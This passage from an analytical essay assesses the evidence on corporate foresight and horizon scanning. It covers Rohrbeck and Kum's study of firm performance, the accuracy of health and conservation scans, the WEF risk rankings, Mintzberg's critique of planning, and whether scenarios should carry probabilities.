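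The figure for market value is less reliable. If the 42 listed firms included the same share of vigilant firms as the full sample, about 15 were vigilant. A single vigilant firm whose value rose tenfold would then account for 60 of the 75 percentage points of average growth. The averages also combine industries with different normal profit margins, such as telecoms and retail. The comparison of outperformers avoids this problem because it ranks each firm within its own industry.

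Thirteen of the 83 firms are missing from the 2015 results. Some may have gone bankrupt or been bought by a competitor. Leaving them out made foresight look less useful than it was if they were mostly unprepared, and more useful than it was if they were mostly well prepared.

The researchers added short accounts of individual firms. A fragrance producer with a central foresight unit launched successful products for customers who wanted organic ingredients. A chemicals supplier that depended on graphite electrodes for 40 per cent of its revenue did not foresee that the electrodes would become a cheap, standard product. These accounts show how foresight might affect profits, but the researchers chose firms whose results already matched their predictions. They did not look as closely at prepared firms that declined or unprepared firms that prospered.

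### Could the prepared firms have risen anyway?

Rohrbeck and Kum also compared firms' preparedness with their profitability in 2008, to check whether well-run firms were just good at everything, including foresight. If so, the most profitable firms should already have been better prepared that year. Instead, they were on average less well prepared than the least profitable firms in their industry.

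Rohrbeck and Kum attribute the reversal to a delay. Firms in difficulty have a reason to look ahead, while successful ones may see no need. Earlier research had similarly found that firms spent more on research and development when they expected disappointing returns. A firm that notices a change must then choose a response and carry it out, so any benefit may take years to show in its profits. This reasonable argument counts against the simplest form of reverse causation, in which profitable firms have good foresight because they can afford it.

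However, the same reversal raises the problem of regression to the mean. A firm's profit in any year depends partly on lasting strengths and partly on temporary conditions, such as a strike or a failed product. Firms at the bottom of their industry are more likely than others to be having an unusually bad year, so on average they will be closer to the middle when measured again. If half of a typical gap were temporary, a firm 10 points below its industry's average in 2008 would, on average, be only 5 points below in 2015, whatever it did about foresight. The financial crisis probably made temporary effects larger than usual in 2008.

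Prepared firms more often started low, so some of them would have risen anyway. This also affects the finding that 40 per cent of vigilant firms moved up at least one performance group, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. Firms that were already outperformers in 2008 could not move up, and the less prepared firms probably included more of these. Comparing prepared and unprepared firms that started in the same group would be fairer, although there may have been too few. Only one vigilant firm, or 5 per cent, moved down, which implies that the comparison included only 20 vigilant firms and that eight of them moved up.

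Regression to the mean can't fully explain why vigilant firms ended up above average, because it would bring struggling firms back towards the average but not past it. Foresight may have caused the improvement, or the cause may have been something else that struggling firms did at the same time, such as cutting costs or replacing their managers. Rohrbeck and Kum recommend larger studies that control for past performance, ownership, investment and research spending.

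### Can an organisation do too much?

None of the "neurotic" firms, whose practices exceeded their apparent need, was an outperformer in its industry. Their average market value fell by 6 per cent, the worst result of the four groups. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest that such firms may lack persistence or fail to carry out their new plans. Managers might also pay so much attention to the distant future that they neglect the present business.

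Another possible explanation is that the over-prepared firms' market value grew slowly because their industries did. A firm can only be over-prepared if its need is below the top level, and most firms in the sample had low maturity, so many of the over-prepared ones probably worked in quiet, predictable industries. If over-prepared firms made up 16 per cent of the listed firms, as they did of the full sample, the 6 per cent fall is an average across only about seven firms.

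Some other evidence supports matching scanning effort to the environment. *Environmental attributes, strategy-making comprehensiveness and firm performance*, a dissertation on computer firms, found better performance where firms matched the thoroughness of their strategy making to the complexity and changeability of their environment. The chief executives in Daft and colleagues' study followed a similar pattern. It also makes sense that a company in a stable market gains little from a tenth scanner. But nobody has shown where returns start to diminish, and evidence from seven firms is not enough to justify closing a scanning unit.

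The 2018 study does not support simply scanning more, either. Only 29 per cent of firms reached the top two levels of maturity, but 36 per cent were vigilant, so at least about a fifth of the vigilant firms had fairly modest practices that suited their undemanding surroundings.

### Separating scanning from everything else

Only eight of the 35 maturity questions were directly about what a firm scanned and which sources it used. Others covered topics such as internal communication, methods of analysis and links with marketing. The invented firm above reached the top level for perceiving change but still counted as "vulnerable" because it was weaker at trying out responses. Even if preparedness raises profits, a firm cannot tell from these results how much of the benefit comes from scanning.

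Most research in the 2020s still treats foresight as a whole. Most studies that isolate scanning date from the 1980s and 1990s, when scanners worked mainly with printed sources and personal contacts.

Research on strategic planning is a useful comparison because planning is the main use for a scan. *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance* (1991) combined 29 samples with a total of 2,496 organisations. Some individual studies had found clear benefits, while others had found no effect or a slightly negative one. Together they showed modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance. The review argues that poor measurement made the relationship look weaker than it was. This is plausible because random errors usually weaken a correlation, but errors that affect both measures in the same direction, such as those caused by a manager's general optimism, can strengthen it.

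If planning as a whole has only a modest link with performance, it would be surprising for scanning, one of its inputs, to triple the growth of a company's market value. A small average benefit seems more likely. Scanning could still be worth its cost, especially if it occasionally prevents a very expensive mistake.

### What would show cause?

A randomised trial would be the most convincing test. A hospital group or a franchise chain could randomly choose half of its sites to start scanning now and have the rest start three years later. Both halves would then have roughly similar shares of good managers, bad years and favourable locations. The results would need to include every site, even those that stopped scanning or closed.

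A third group should hold the same number of planning meetings but receive no scan, so that the researchers can separate the effect of scanning from the effect of regular discussion.

Such a trial would have to be large if it measured only profits, because so much else affects them. It would need nearly 400 organisations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of one-fifth of the standard deviation in profits between organisations. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by also recording when each site first discussed a new regulation or a rival's product, whether its plan changed, and how soon it acted.

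Where randomisation is impossible, researchers could follow organisations for several years before and after they begin to scan, and compare them with similar ones that do not. The earlier results would show whether an organisation had started scanning when its performance was unusually poor. A legal requirement to scan could also help if it applied to some firms and not others. Rohrbeck and Kum describe German law as requiring listed companies to have a foresight system, but say the rule is hard to enforce without a clear way to measure such systems. The law would make a poor experiment unless researchers could tell which companies had complied.

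## How often do flagged issues turn out to matter?

A more direct way to judge a scan is to wait a few years and compare its predictions with what happened. Health services tried this early, probably because a new drug or device is easier to follow than a social trend. Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre looked for new health technologies and predicted their impact. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues checked these predictions against expert opinion three to five years later in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004). They knew of no earlier study that had quantified the accuracy of such a system.

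They treated the centre's predictions like medical test results. A doctor wants to know how often a positive result means the patient has the disease, and how often a negative result means the patient does not. Here, a positive result was a prediction that a technology would have a significant impact, and the impact corresponded to the disease.

| Measure | Question it answers | Result | 95% interval |
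|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Of the technologies that mattered, what share had the centre flagged? | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | Of the technologies that did not matter, what share had it left unflagged? | 73% | 64–80% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the flagged technologies, what share mattered? | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value | Of the unflagged technologies, what share did not matter? | 98% | 92–99% |

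The centre had flagged most of the technologies that mattered, but about six out of every seven flags were false alarms.

### Why most flags were false alarms

The hit rate was low mainly because few new technologies matter. The four results imply that the base rate, the share of all candidates that turn out to matter, was about 6 per cent. If the base rate is *p*, the share of correct flags is 0.71*p* ÷ (0.71*p* + 0.27(1 − *p*)), where 0.27 is the share of unimportant technologies that the centre flagged. Setting this equal to 0.14 gives a *p* of just under 0.06.

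The table shows what would happen to 1,000 technologies at that rate.

| | Mattered | Did not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 43 | 254 | 297 |
| Not flagged | 17 | 686 | 703 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The centre wrongly flagged only 27 per cent of the unimportant technologies, but there were so many of these that false flags far outnumbered correct ones. The flags were still informative. A flagged technology had about a 14 per cent chance of mattering, compared with 6 per cent for all technologies and about 2 per cent for unflagged ones.

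The negative predictive value of 98 per cent is only a small improvement on predicting that no technology will ever matter. That prediction would be right 94 per cent of the time, even though it would be no use to a health service.

The same scanners would have a much higher hit rate in a field where more issues matter. If their sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, 5 per cent of their flags would be correct at a base rate of 2 per cent, 40 per cent at 20 per cent, and 72 per cent at 50 per cent. A hit rate is therefore weak evidence of scanners' skill unless the base rate is also known.

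Success rates can vary a lot between fields. *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, included a long list of technology forecasts. About 80 per cent of those on computers and communication were later judged correct, but no more than half in any other field, according to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Although these were forecasts rather than scanning hits, the difference is a reason not to apply the 6 per cent from British health care to fields such as forestry or education.

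### Is a 14 per cent hit rate good enough?

The centre produced about six false alarms for every hit, so its flags were worth following up if one early warning was worth more than the cost of looking at seven technologies. That seems likely if looking means writing a short briefing. If every flag led the health service to buy equipment, the cost would outweigh the benefit.

A stricter system would produce fewer false alarms but might miss more issues that matter. For half of its flags to be correct without losing any hits, the centre would have had to cut its false alarms from 254 to 43, which requires a specificity above 95 per cent.

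A good filter can sometimes remove a lot of material while losing few signals. *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework* describes a test at the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, which scans news and other open sources for signs of disease outbreaks. Over two weeks in 2023, its staff reported 20 signals. A broad collection of 35,546 articles contained 16 of them on the day of screening, and a filtered collection of 1,138 articles, 97 per cent smaller, contained 15. The four signals missing from the broad collection came from restricted official sources, such as a European early warning system, so reading more news would not have helped.

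Even in the filtered collection, only about 13 articles in every 1,000 yielded a signal. The test also counted a signal as real if staff had thought it worth reporting, which is a much easier standard to meet than an outbreak becoming serious. Scans for emerging issues also can't filter by a rough description of what they are looking for, as searches for outbreaks can.

### How reliable is the 2004 test?

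The interval for sensitivity is wide because very few of the technologies were important. The percentages and intervals suggest that the sample probably contained about 118 technologies, of which only seven mattered. The centre would have flagged five of these, along with about 30 that did not matter. If the experts had decided that one of the two it missed did not matter after all, its sensitivity would have been 83 per cent instead of 71.

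If the true sensitivity were 36 per cent, the bottom of the interval, the centre would have done little better than chance. It flagged about 30 per cent of all the technologies, so random flagging would have caught about 30 per cent of the important ones.

Simpson and colleagues judged the accuracy acceptable, but warned that expert opinion was an imperfect standard and could have biased the results. The 71 per cent sensitivity covers only technologies the centre had noticed, so an important technology it never noticed could not count as a miss. The share of all important technologies that it correctly identified was probably lower.

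*Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity* (Packer, Fung and Stevens, 2012) compared the centre's work on drugs with databases of emerging technologies kept by its users and by collaborators abroad. This could reveal technologies the centre had never noticed. The databases stood in for a list of drugs likely to be significant. However, they were also lists of what people expected to matter. If scanners in several countries read the same journals and company announcements, they may all miss the same drug.

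### The first conservation scan, ten years later

The annual conservation scan is a harder test for scanning, because its issues range from new technologies to changes in bacteria. Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, reviewed the 15 issues from the first scan, in 2009, using scientific literature and news media. They judged that five had become prominent and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six others had moderate effects, one had minor effects and three had not emerged.

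Of the conservation panel's 15 issues, 11 (73 per cent) mattered if moderate effects count, and five (33 per cent) if only widespread effects count. Because there were only 15 issues, the 95 per cent interval for the lower rate is wide, at roughly 15 to 58 per cent. The higher rate is about five times that of the British health scanners, but the two are not directly comparable because the conservation reviewers waited ten years instead of three to five and used a different standard.

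The review also combined prominence with effects, though a prominent issue may have had little effect. By 2019, for example, people had written a lot about synthetic meat, but it can hardly have had much effect on farmland or wildlife. Singapore became the first country to approve the sale of meat grown from animal cells in December 2020, nearly two years after the review appeared.

Counting publications can also mislead because researchers publish more papers on most subjects every year, so an issue can appear to grow even if it is no more important than before. The review also found that 12 conservation organisations had become more aware of most of the issues and more involved in them. This could be because the issues had grown, or because a well-known journal had published a list of them.

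The best comparison would be with the issues that the 2009 panel considered and rejected. If 73 per cent of those had also had moderate or widespread effects, the panel would have done no better than random selection, whereas a figure of only 10 per cent would have shown great skill. The review covered only the final 15 issues, so nobody can calculate the scan's sensitivity, specificity or base rate from it.

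In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, the organisers (Sutherland and Ockendon, 2019) wrote that almost all the issues had become more important since 2009, though some, such as changes in denitrifying bacteria, had not. "Almost all" is generous, because three of the 15 issues had not emerged and a fourth had had little effect.

Sutherland and Ockendon also say that the most successful issues are often specific, such as invasive lionfish colonising the Atlantic. Specific issues are easier to grade too. A diver can check whether lionfish have reached a reef, but almost any news could seem to confirm a vague issue such as "changing oceans".

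### How long should a test wait?

Some issues may take more than ten years to emerge. Hines and eight colleagues followed six emerging issues from the US Forest Service's scan for about five years and found that change was much slower than people tend to think. The three conservation issues that had not emerged by 2019 could therefore still do so.

A test with no deadline cannot count any issue as a failure, so scanners need to set a date in advance. The 2004 health test allowed three to five years, which may have been too short for some devices and treatments. If a few of the 30 or so apparent false alarms mattered later, the centre's true hit rate was higher than 14 per cent.

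### Looking back at the issues from 2016

The conservation panel now looks back each year at the scan from ten years earlier. In the 2026 scan, Sutherland and colleagues discussed six issues from 2016.

| Issue in 2016 | What the panel reported ten years later |
|---|---|
| Artificial superintelligence | AI had spread to conservation tasks such as identifying species, analysing data and making maps |
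| China's "ecological civilisation" policies | By 2018, China had marked out 0.61 million square kilometres for protection in 15 provinces, and planned to reach at least 3.15 million |
| Unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean | An international agreement had prevented it from 2021, for at least 16 years |
| Sound recorders that detect illegal logging and hunting | The technology had developed quite rapidly, and AI had made the recordings easier to analyse |
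| Rising levels of testosterone in water | People were using more testosterone, and it was becoming clear that even low concentrations could affect aquatic life |
| Satellite access to ships' identification signals | Coverage had expanded, but the data still under-recorded industrial fishing in many regions |

*A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2016* (2016) identified 15 issues, but the look-back covers only six of them, and the panel does not explain how it chose those six. Five of the six mattered, if we leave out Arctic fishing because it never happened. The true hit rate for all 15 could therefore be anywhere from 33 per cent (five issues), if none of the other nine mattered, to 93 per cent (14 issues), if all nine did.

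The panel was also lenient with some of the six. It had flagged artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but the look-back mostly describes the use of AI for routine conservation work. AI has become much more important since 2016, so the panel deserves some credit for drawing attention to it then, but a strict grader would ask whether the issue that mattered was the one it flagged. The panel had also flagged rising concentrations of testosterone in water. It cited greater use and evidence of harm, but gave no measurements to show that concentrations had risen.

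### Does a later assessment show that a scan was right?

Before a health service adopts a new technology, an agency often carries out a full assessment of how well the technology works and what it costs. Researchers can therefore check health agencies' scans by counting how many of the flagged technologies later received a full assessment.

*PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) reports how many technologies flagged by RedETS, Spain's network of health technology assessment agencies, went on to have full assessments. Between 2016 and 2023 the network identified 338 emerging technologies other than drugs, such as medical devices and diagnostic tests. About two-thirds came from its three main sources: the biomedical press, the research database PubMed, and industry. In a preliminary analysis, about 69 of the 223 technologies from these sources (31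 per cent) had full assessments, and the scan had identified all of them three years before the assessment.

Three years' warning is useful. But the 31 per cent measures how often agencies went on to assess what the scanners had found. An assessment does not show that a technology mattered, because it may conclude that the technology is useless, or good but too expensive. Agencies may also have assessed some technologies because the scan drew attention to them, which would have raised the percentage.

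The figure could also be too low, because technologies that the scan identified in 2022 or 2023 had little time to reach a full assessment. To find what the scan missed, the researchers would need to take all the assessed technologies and count those it had never flagged.

In England, the Innovation Observatory, a research centre at Newcastle University, tells the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) about medicines that it may need to assess. Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*, followed up the 693 topics that the observatory submitted between April 2017 and October 2021. A topic was a medicine for a particular condition, and NICE gave priority to 94 per cent of them. By November 2021 their progress was as follows:

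- 70 had published guidance
- 133 were in progress
- 149 had a proposed assessment
- 137 were still at the scoping stage, where NICE works out what an assessment should cover
- 137 had stopped, either temporarily or for good
- 27 had gone back to the observatory for further monitoring, most often because it had submitted them too early.

The observatory submitted topics 17 to 20 months before it expected a medicine to be licensed, so many of the later ones could not yet have had published guidance, and the 10 per cent is therefore not a hit rate. The 94 per cent shows that the observatory knew what NICE wanted to hear about, which is valuable. It does not measure accuracy, because NICE gave these topics priority before anyone knew how the medicines would turn out.

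The reasons for stopping also had little to do with whether a medicine was important. The main reasons were that companies withdrew their licence applications or chose not to send evidence to NICE, with failed trials and other trial problems third. A company may give up on an effective medicine in Britain for commercial reasons, and scanners who called that medicine important would still have been right about its medical value.

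Khan and colleagues call the companies' decisions wild cards, which is a strange name because a wild card is supposed to be improbable. About a fifth of all the topics stopped, mostly because of such decisions. Scanners can expect some companies to withdraw, although they cannot know which ones.

### What do scans miss?

Misses are harder to count than false alarms because there is no list of them. A researcher has to start from an issue that turned out to matter and check whether earlier scans included it.

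The conservation scan itself began with an issue that conservationists had missed. In his 2006 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. According to Sutherland and Ockendon, conservationists had not discussed the possible environmental harm, which only became apparent much later. Bill Sutherland thought they could have foreseen it if anyone had been looking, and this led to the first scan.

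The best-known recent test is the COVID-19 pandemic. The World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2020* (2020) ranked 30 global risks using a survey of business leaders, officials, academics and others. Respondents scored each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. The likelihood score covered the next ten years, according to IISD's *Environmental hazards feature in 2020 global risk report*. Infectious diseases ranked tenth for impact and outside the top ten for likelihood. The five risks rated most likely were all environmental.

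Knutson (2020), in *The World Economic Forum on Pandemic Alert*, points out that the report came out on 15 January 2020, eight days before the lockdown of Wuhan, and did not mention COVID-19. Still, it was not a complete miss. Knutson also notes that every edition had included infectious disease among its risks, and that the 2020 edition warned that no country was fully prepared for an epidemic or pandemic. The chapter on health gave a good warning, but a reader who looked only at the rankings would probably have worked on something else first.

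A risk can be less likely than ten others and still happen, so its occurrence does not prove a low ranking false. A score of 2 or 3 out of 5 is also too vague to check against events. The rankings can only be judged by whether they helped people prepare for the right things, and in this case they did not help much.

The rankings also seem to follow the news. Pandemics were among the top five risks for impact in 2007 and 2008, and infectious diseases returned to the top five in 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. They had fallen to tenth by 2020. A year later they were first, according to Down To Earth's *Infectious diseases bigger global threat than climate change*. Part of that rise was reasonable, because people had just learned how much damage a pandemic could do, but it came too late to serve as a warning.

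The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) draws on the views of more than 1,300 experts to rank risks separately for 2026, the period to 2028 and the period to 2036. The rankings for the shorter periods should be easier to compare with events while people still remember them.

A scan that looked only for new issues, like the conservation panel's, would probably have left pandemics out altogether.

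### When a warning works

The Arctic fishing issue from 2016 shows how hard it can be to tell a false alarm from a successful warning. The panel warned that unregulated fishing could begin in the central Arctic Ocean as the sea ice shrank. It did not begin, because the countries most likely to fish there agreed not to. Someone who checked only whether fishing had begun would count the issue as a false alarm, although the danger may have been real and averted by the agreement.

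It would also be wrong to credit the scan with the agreement, because the five countries with Arctic coasts had signed a declaration on the subject in July 2015, before the 2016 scan appeared. Sutherland and colleagues themselves say it is not possible to determine whether listing an issue in a scan affected what happened to it.

The problem is greater in health care, where Simpson and colleagues note that the main purpose of an early warning system is to help control how new technologies spread. Acting on a correct warning can therefore make the system look less accurate. If the health service had acted on the centre's 43 correct flags and prevented 20 of those technologies from having a large impact, only 23 of the centre's 297 flags would look correct, and its hit rate would fall from 14 to 8 per cent. Its sensitivity would appear to fall from 71 to 58 per cent, since only 40 technologies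 would have had a large impact.

A scan can also have the opposite effect if it encourages researchers and journalists to write about an issue and their articles later count as evidence that it mattered. Nobody can tell which effect is larger without a record of what people did after reading the scan.

Graders can reduce the problem by checking each step of the expected change as well as its final effect. For Arctic fishing, they could ask whether the ice had retreated, whether fish had moved north and whether fleets had shown any interest before the agreement. In health care, they could compare countries. If a technology spread quickly wherever nobody tried to control it, British scanners were probably right to flag it, even if it had little impact in Britain.

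### Who does the grading?

Scanners have done much of the assessment themselves. Members of the conservation panel reviewed their own issues, and researchers at the Innovation Observatory followed up the topics it had sent to NICE. They know the subject well and have the records, but they have an interest in a good result and some freedom to decide what counts as one. The 2004 test was stronger in this respect because it used expert opinion as its standard and included technologies the centre had not flagged.

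Poor reporting makes it hard for outsiders to check how often flagged issues turn out to matter. Gonzalez-Moral, Fairweather and colleagues knew of no standard for reporting scans in health care, so in *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) they adapted a checklist for reviews of research and applied it to 17 of the Innovation Observatory's own reports from 2017 to 2024. Of the 35 items, 20 appeared in fewer than half of the reports to which they applied. Every report gave its criteria for including a technology, but only 38 per cent gave the search strategy and 46 per cent described the selection process. None mentioned a protocol (a plan written before the work begins) or assessed how certain its evidence was.

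Some of these gaps matter less than others. A scan of early signs has little solid evidence to assess, and Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues made some of the items on certainty optional. Their checklist is also a prototype, tested only on reports from their own organisation, and they plan to consult outside experts. But the missing protocols are a serious problem for testing a scan later, because without a protocol a grader cannot tell whether the scanners defined success before or after they knew the results.

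The 2026 conservation panel has most of what a better test would need. Its members scored 88 issues for effects over the next five to ten years and picked 15, so there is a record of the rejected issues too. In 2036, people outside the panel could grade all 88 without knowing which ones it had picked.

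## Why is a scan a weak basis for a forecast, and what would strengthen it?

Most scanning hits are hard to grade as forecasts because they lack a precise prediction. For example, one of the 2026 conservation issues is the plastic cable that drones leave behind in Ukraine. By 2036 somebody will probably have found dead birds tangled in it, but it is hard to say whether that would make the issue a success, because its score from 1 to 1,000 does not specify a number of birds, an area or a probability. This weakness is the easiest to fix, since a scanner can often add a date and a measurable condition in a few minutes.

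Choosing issues for novelty and large effects also favours unlikely ones, because changes that are both likely and serious are usually well known already. Every panel overrates some issues and underrates others. When it picks the top 15 of 88, the overrated ones are more likely to get in, so the final 15 will probably matter less on average than their scores suggest. The list can still be informative, as the British health scanners' flags were, but it doesn't show that all 15 things are going to happen.

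Early signs also look clearer afterwards than they did at the time. Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire (2017), in *Enhancing Horizon Scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios*, describe the mortgage division of a British bank at the end of 2007. House prices had risen for 15 years, and the division's top managers were considering a mortgage that parents could hand down to their children. Rowe and colleagues suggest that a better method would have led the managers to watch for borrowers who could not keep up their payments. Perhaps it would have, but the researchers chose that sign about ten years later, knowing about the crash. A manager in 2007 could have listed dozens of things to watch, such as interest rates, unemployment and new building, without knowing which would matter most.

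The best protection against hindsight is a dated record of every hit, including those that led nowhere. Many scanning systems already keep one. Hindsight is therefore a bigger problem for arguments that rely on famous examples than for teams that check their own records.

Another limit is that scanners mostly record what somebody has published. *Monitoring Emerging Issues* (Hines, Baldwin and colleagues, 2021) describes a pilot that searched for news about six emerging issues in American forestry. In spring 2020, the number of items fell sharply because the pandemic had taken over the news, not because change in the forests had slowed. The team also suspected that good publicity had raised the count for "vertical forests", which are buildings with trees growing on them. Counts of hits therefore measure attention as well as change. This matters less for issues where attention is part of the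 change. For example, a ban on plastic microbeads is more likely if the public is worried about them.

Finally, as Rowe and colleagues point out, horizon scanning picks up changes that have already left some evidence, but a sudden break can put a market or a government on a path that earlier trends did not indicate. Interactions between trends also make forecasting harder, even without a sudden break. By 2019, for example, Canada had changed its building codes to allow tall wooden buildings, while the American concrete industry was questioning their safety. A scanner could record both facts without knowing which would have more effect in the United States.

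Breaks and interactions would trouble any forecaster, however skilled. They are a reason to give cautious probabilities, and the usual scan gives none.

### Mintzberg's argument against planning

The management scholar Henry Mintzberg thought the problem lay in planning itself, by which he meant a formal procedure that produces an integrated set of decisions. In *Rethinking Strategic Planning* (1994), he argues that such a plan fixes a course of action, so it makes sense only if the organisation can control its environment, predict it, or assume that it will stay the same. He calls this the "fallacy of predetermination". He adds that planners also assume the environment will not change while they work.

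He relies on the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis for evidence. Makridakis accepted that some repeating patterns, such as seasonal ones, are predictable. But he thought it "practically impossible" to forecast discontinuities such as a new technology or a price rise, and said an organisation could do little except prepare to react quickly. In a review with Robin Hogarth, Makridakis called forecasts of two years or more notoriously inaccurate.

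In 1965, Ansoff advised firms to plan as far ahead as they could forecast to within about 20 per cent. Mintzberg asked how a firm could know how far ahead that was. A firm can find out roughly by keeping its forecasts and later checking them against what happened, but this takes years, and the answer may no longer hold after a sudden change.

The argument applies only in part to scanning. If planners turn a scan's findings into fixed assumptions for the next five years, the plan becomes more up to date but no more flexible. Ansoff's later proposal, to watch a weak signal and expand the response as knowledge improves, depends much less on prediction. Mintzberg also argues, in the second part of *Rethinking Strategic Planning*, that planners can usefully supply analysis that busy managers might otherwise overlook. Scanning could fit that role quite well.

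### Is scanning about preparedness instead?

People who run scans often reply that they are not trying to predict anything. Cuhls describes foresight, which scanning serves, as a way of bringing longer-term considerations into decisions, not as prediction. For futures that leave no trace in the present, Rowe and colleagues recommend that an organisation limit its possible losses while staying open to gains, an approach they call "antifragile". A university with healthy reserves and short leases, for instance, would cope better with a sudden fall in student numbers, whatever the cause.

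This is a good reply where one measure helps in many circumstances, but few organisations have the resources to prepare for everything. The 2026 conservation panel dropped 73 of its 88 issues, and a planner who reads the other 15 will probably act on only a few of them. Choosing between issues usually involves a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes it down.

If a measure costs £20,000 and would prevent a loss of £1 million, it pays for itself on average when the chance of the loss is above 2 per cent. A planner who rejects it on grounds of cost is in effect judging that the chance is lower. Organisations that multiply probability by impact make this kind of judgement openly. It is less open in the scores of conservation panellists, but one who gives a little-known issue 900 out of 1,000 must think it fairly likely to have substantial effects.

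Defenders of scanning must therefore claim some accuracy, though they can reasonably claim less than a forecaster would. A planner who estimates a 5 per cent chance when the true figure is 15 per cent will still buy the £20,000 measure. Some practitioners go too far and talk as if nothing could be known about the future. If that were true, planners would have no reason to prepare for one issue before another. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with Peter Scoblic, who writes about strategy under uncertainty, criticises this habit.

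### Monitoring with indicators and thresholds

A single hit shows that something has happened once. To find out whether an issue is growing, someone has to keep following it. Hines and colleagues designed their pilot for the U.S. Forest Service's small team of volunteers, so they wanted a method that added little work. One of their issues, the "coming age of wood" (the spread of advanced wood products), illustrates their five steps.

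1. **Define the issue.** The team described each issue in neutral words and decided how broad it should be.
2. **Choose indicators.** These were search terms. For wood they included "wood skyscrapers" and "cross-laminated", after a type of engineered timber.
3. **Search.** Team members looked for new items that matched the terms.
4. **Keep other relevant items.** An article that matched none of the terms might show that the issue was changing.
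5. **Tag everything.** Each item received a date, a type of source, a time horizon and standard keywords. Without an agreed keyword, "plyscrapers" and "tall wood buildings" would have counted as different subjects.

The team set the thresholds between the Forest Service's three horizons at 15 and 5 years from the present. Decision makers should already be dealing with an issue less than five years away. The team judged how far an issue had moved partly from the number of items about it and partly from who published them. It expected specialist blogs and scientific journals to cover an issue first, followed by trade and government publications, and then the mainstream news.

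Before the pilot, the team tested the idea on articles about wood already in the Forest Service's library. It found 7 items from 2014 and 2015 combined, 14 from 2016 and 27 from 2019. Mainstream outlets had published one of the 2016 items and six of the 2019 items. The team concluded that the issue had moved from the far horizon to the middle horizon.

The total is weak evidence for this. The scanning system began only in 2016, and scanners tend to pick up recent articles, so the counts for earlier years may be low only because nobody was scanning yet. The growing share from mainstream outlets is stronger evidence because it does not depend on how many items the volunteers collected, although it could reflect a change in what they read.

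The pilot collected 110 items on the six issues. The team judged that forests and human health had moved furthest, mainly because of interest in "forest bathing", or spending time among trees for one's health, and that vertical forests had moved least, despite their publicity. But team members placed the issues on the horizons by judgement, and the pilot was too short to show whether an issue that crossed a threshold would go on to matter. Hines and colleagues also recognise that more hits may mean an issue is spreading into new subjects rather than getting closer.

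An organisation could improve on a scan by measuring the change itself instead of the coverage of it, and by deciding on a response in advance. A regional forester might agree to review timber supplies if cities in the region approve more than ten wooden buildings of over eight storeys in one year. People would then know when to act without having to estimate a probability. A forecaster could also use the yearly figures as a starting point.

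### Using scenarios to direct the search

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Writing scenarios before a scan can help scanners decide what to look for. Rowe and colleagues found 22 studies that combined the two methods, but only six gave any detail on how to identify weak signals. They thought the existing advice led to a search that was either unfocused or limited by the scenarios the organisation already had. They therefore adapted the Backwards Logic Method, which starts with the organisation's objectives and works back to possible causes.

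A British university tried it during the Brexit negotiations. Participants listed objectives such as recruiting more students and making a surplus. For each, they imagined an extreme but plausible success and failure, such as 25 per cent more students or over 10 per cent fewer. Then they asked what could cause each result. The university might make a large loss, for example, if a poor rating in a new government assessment of teaching put off British students while tighter immigration rules reduced the number from overseas.

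The participants next looked for a different route to the same loss. The government might fall, and a new Labour government might replace tuition fees with too little public money. This seemed plausible enough that they considered a worse outcome than they had first imagined, in which a significant number of universities went bankrupt. Last, they took the earliest events in each chain as warning signs, including a stalemate in the negotiations and a lost by-election that weakened the government's majority.

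A scanner with this list knows what to look for and why it matters to the university. But a lost by-election is front-page news, so the university had little need for a scan to detect it. The method is probably better at showing why familiar news is relevant than at finding obscure signals. It also depends on what the participants can imagine. Rowe and colleagues suggest asking knowledgeable outsiders to rate the same causes, which the university did not do. A cause that outsiders rate as much more important and uncertain than insiders do may be a blind spot.

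The Conservatives won the next general election, in 2019, and tuition fees remained. The participants had called a Labour victory plausible without saying how likely it was, so the result does not make the exercise a failure, but they could also learn little from it about their judgement.

### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Practitioners have argued for decades about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) traces the use of scenarios in planning to Herman Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in the 1950s. Kahn described how a nuclear war might start, and insisted that his descriptions were hypothetical. Pierre Wack, who made scenarios famous at Shell in the 1970s, also refused to use probabilities. He thought that companies relied too heavily on statistical forecasts, and that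 numbers would make his scenarios look like more of them. Ian Wilson used probabilities in an early project at General Electric, but later adopted Wack's approach.

Opponents of giving scenarios probabilities say the numbers suggest too much precision and encourage managers to plan only for the most likely scenario. They add that teams can often agree on a plausible story but rarely on a number. Millett replies that managers favour some scenarios anyway, usually those that suit the company's culture or their own hopes. Having to give a probability makes them explain their assumptions, and they can revise the figure when they learn something new.

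Millett worked on more than 100 scenario projects, mostly using a version of the cross-impact matrix, which Morrison and Held recommended to colleges. Millett therefore has long experience with the method but also a professional interest in defending it. This version handles up to 24 factors, each with two to four possible outcomes, and shows which scenarios are most likely. Millett recommends it only for organisations that have the time and money, are comfortable with probabilities and value quantitative work.

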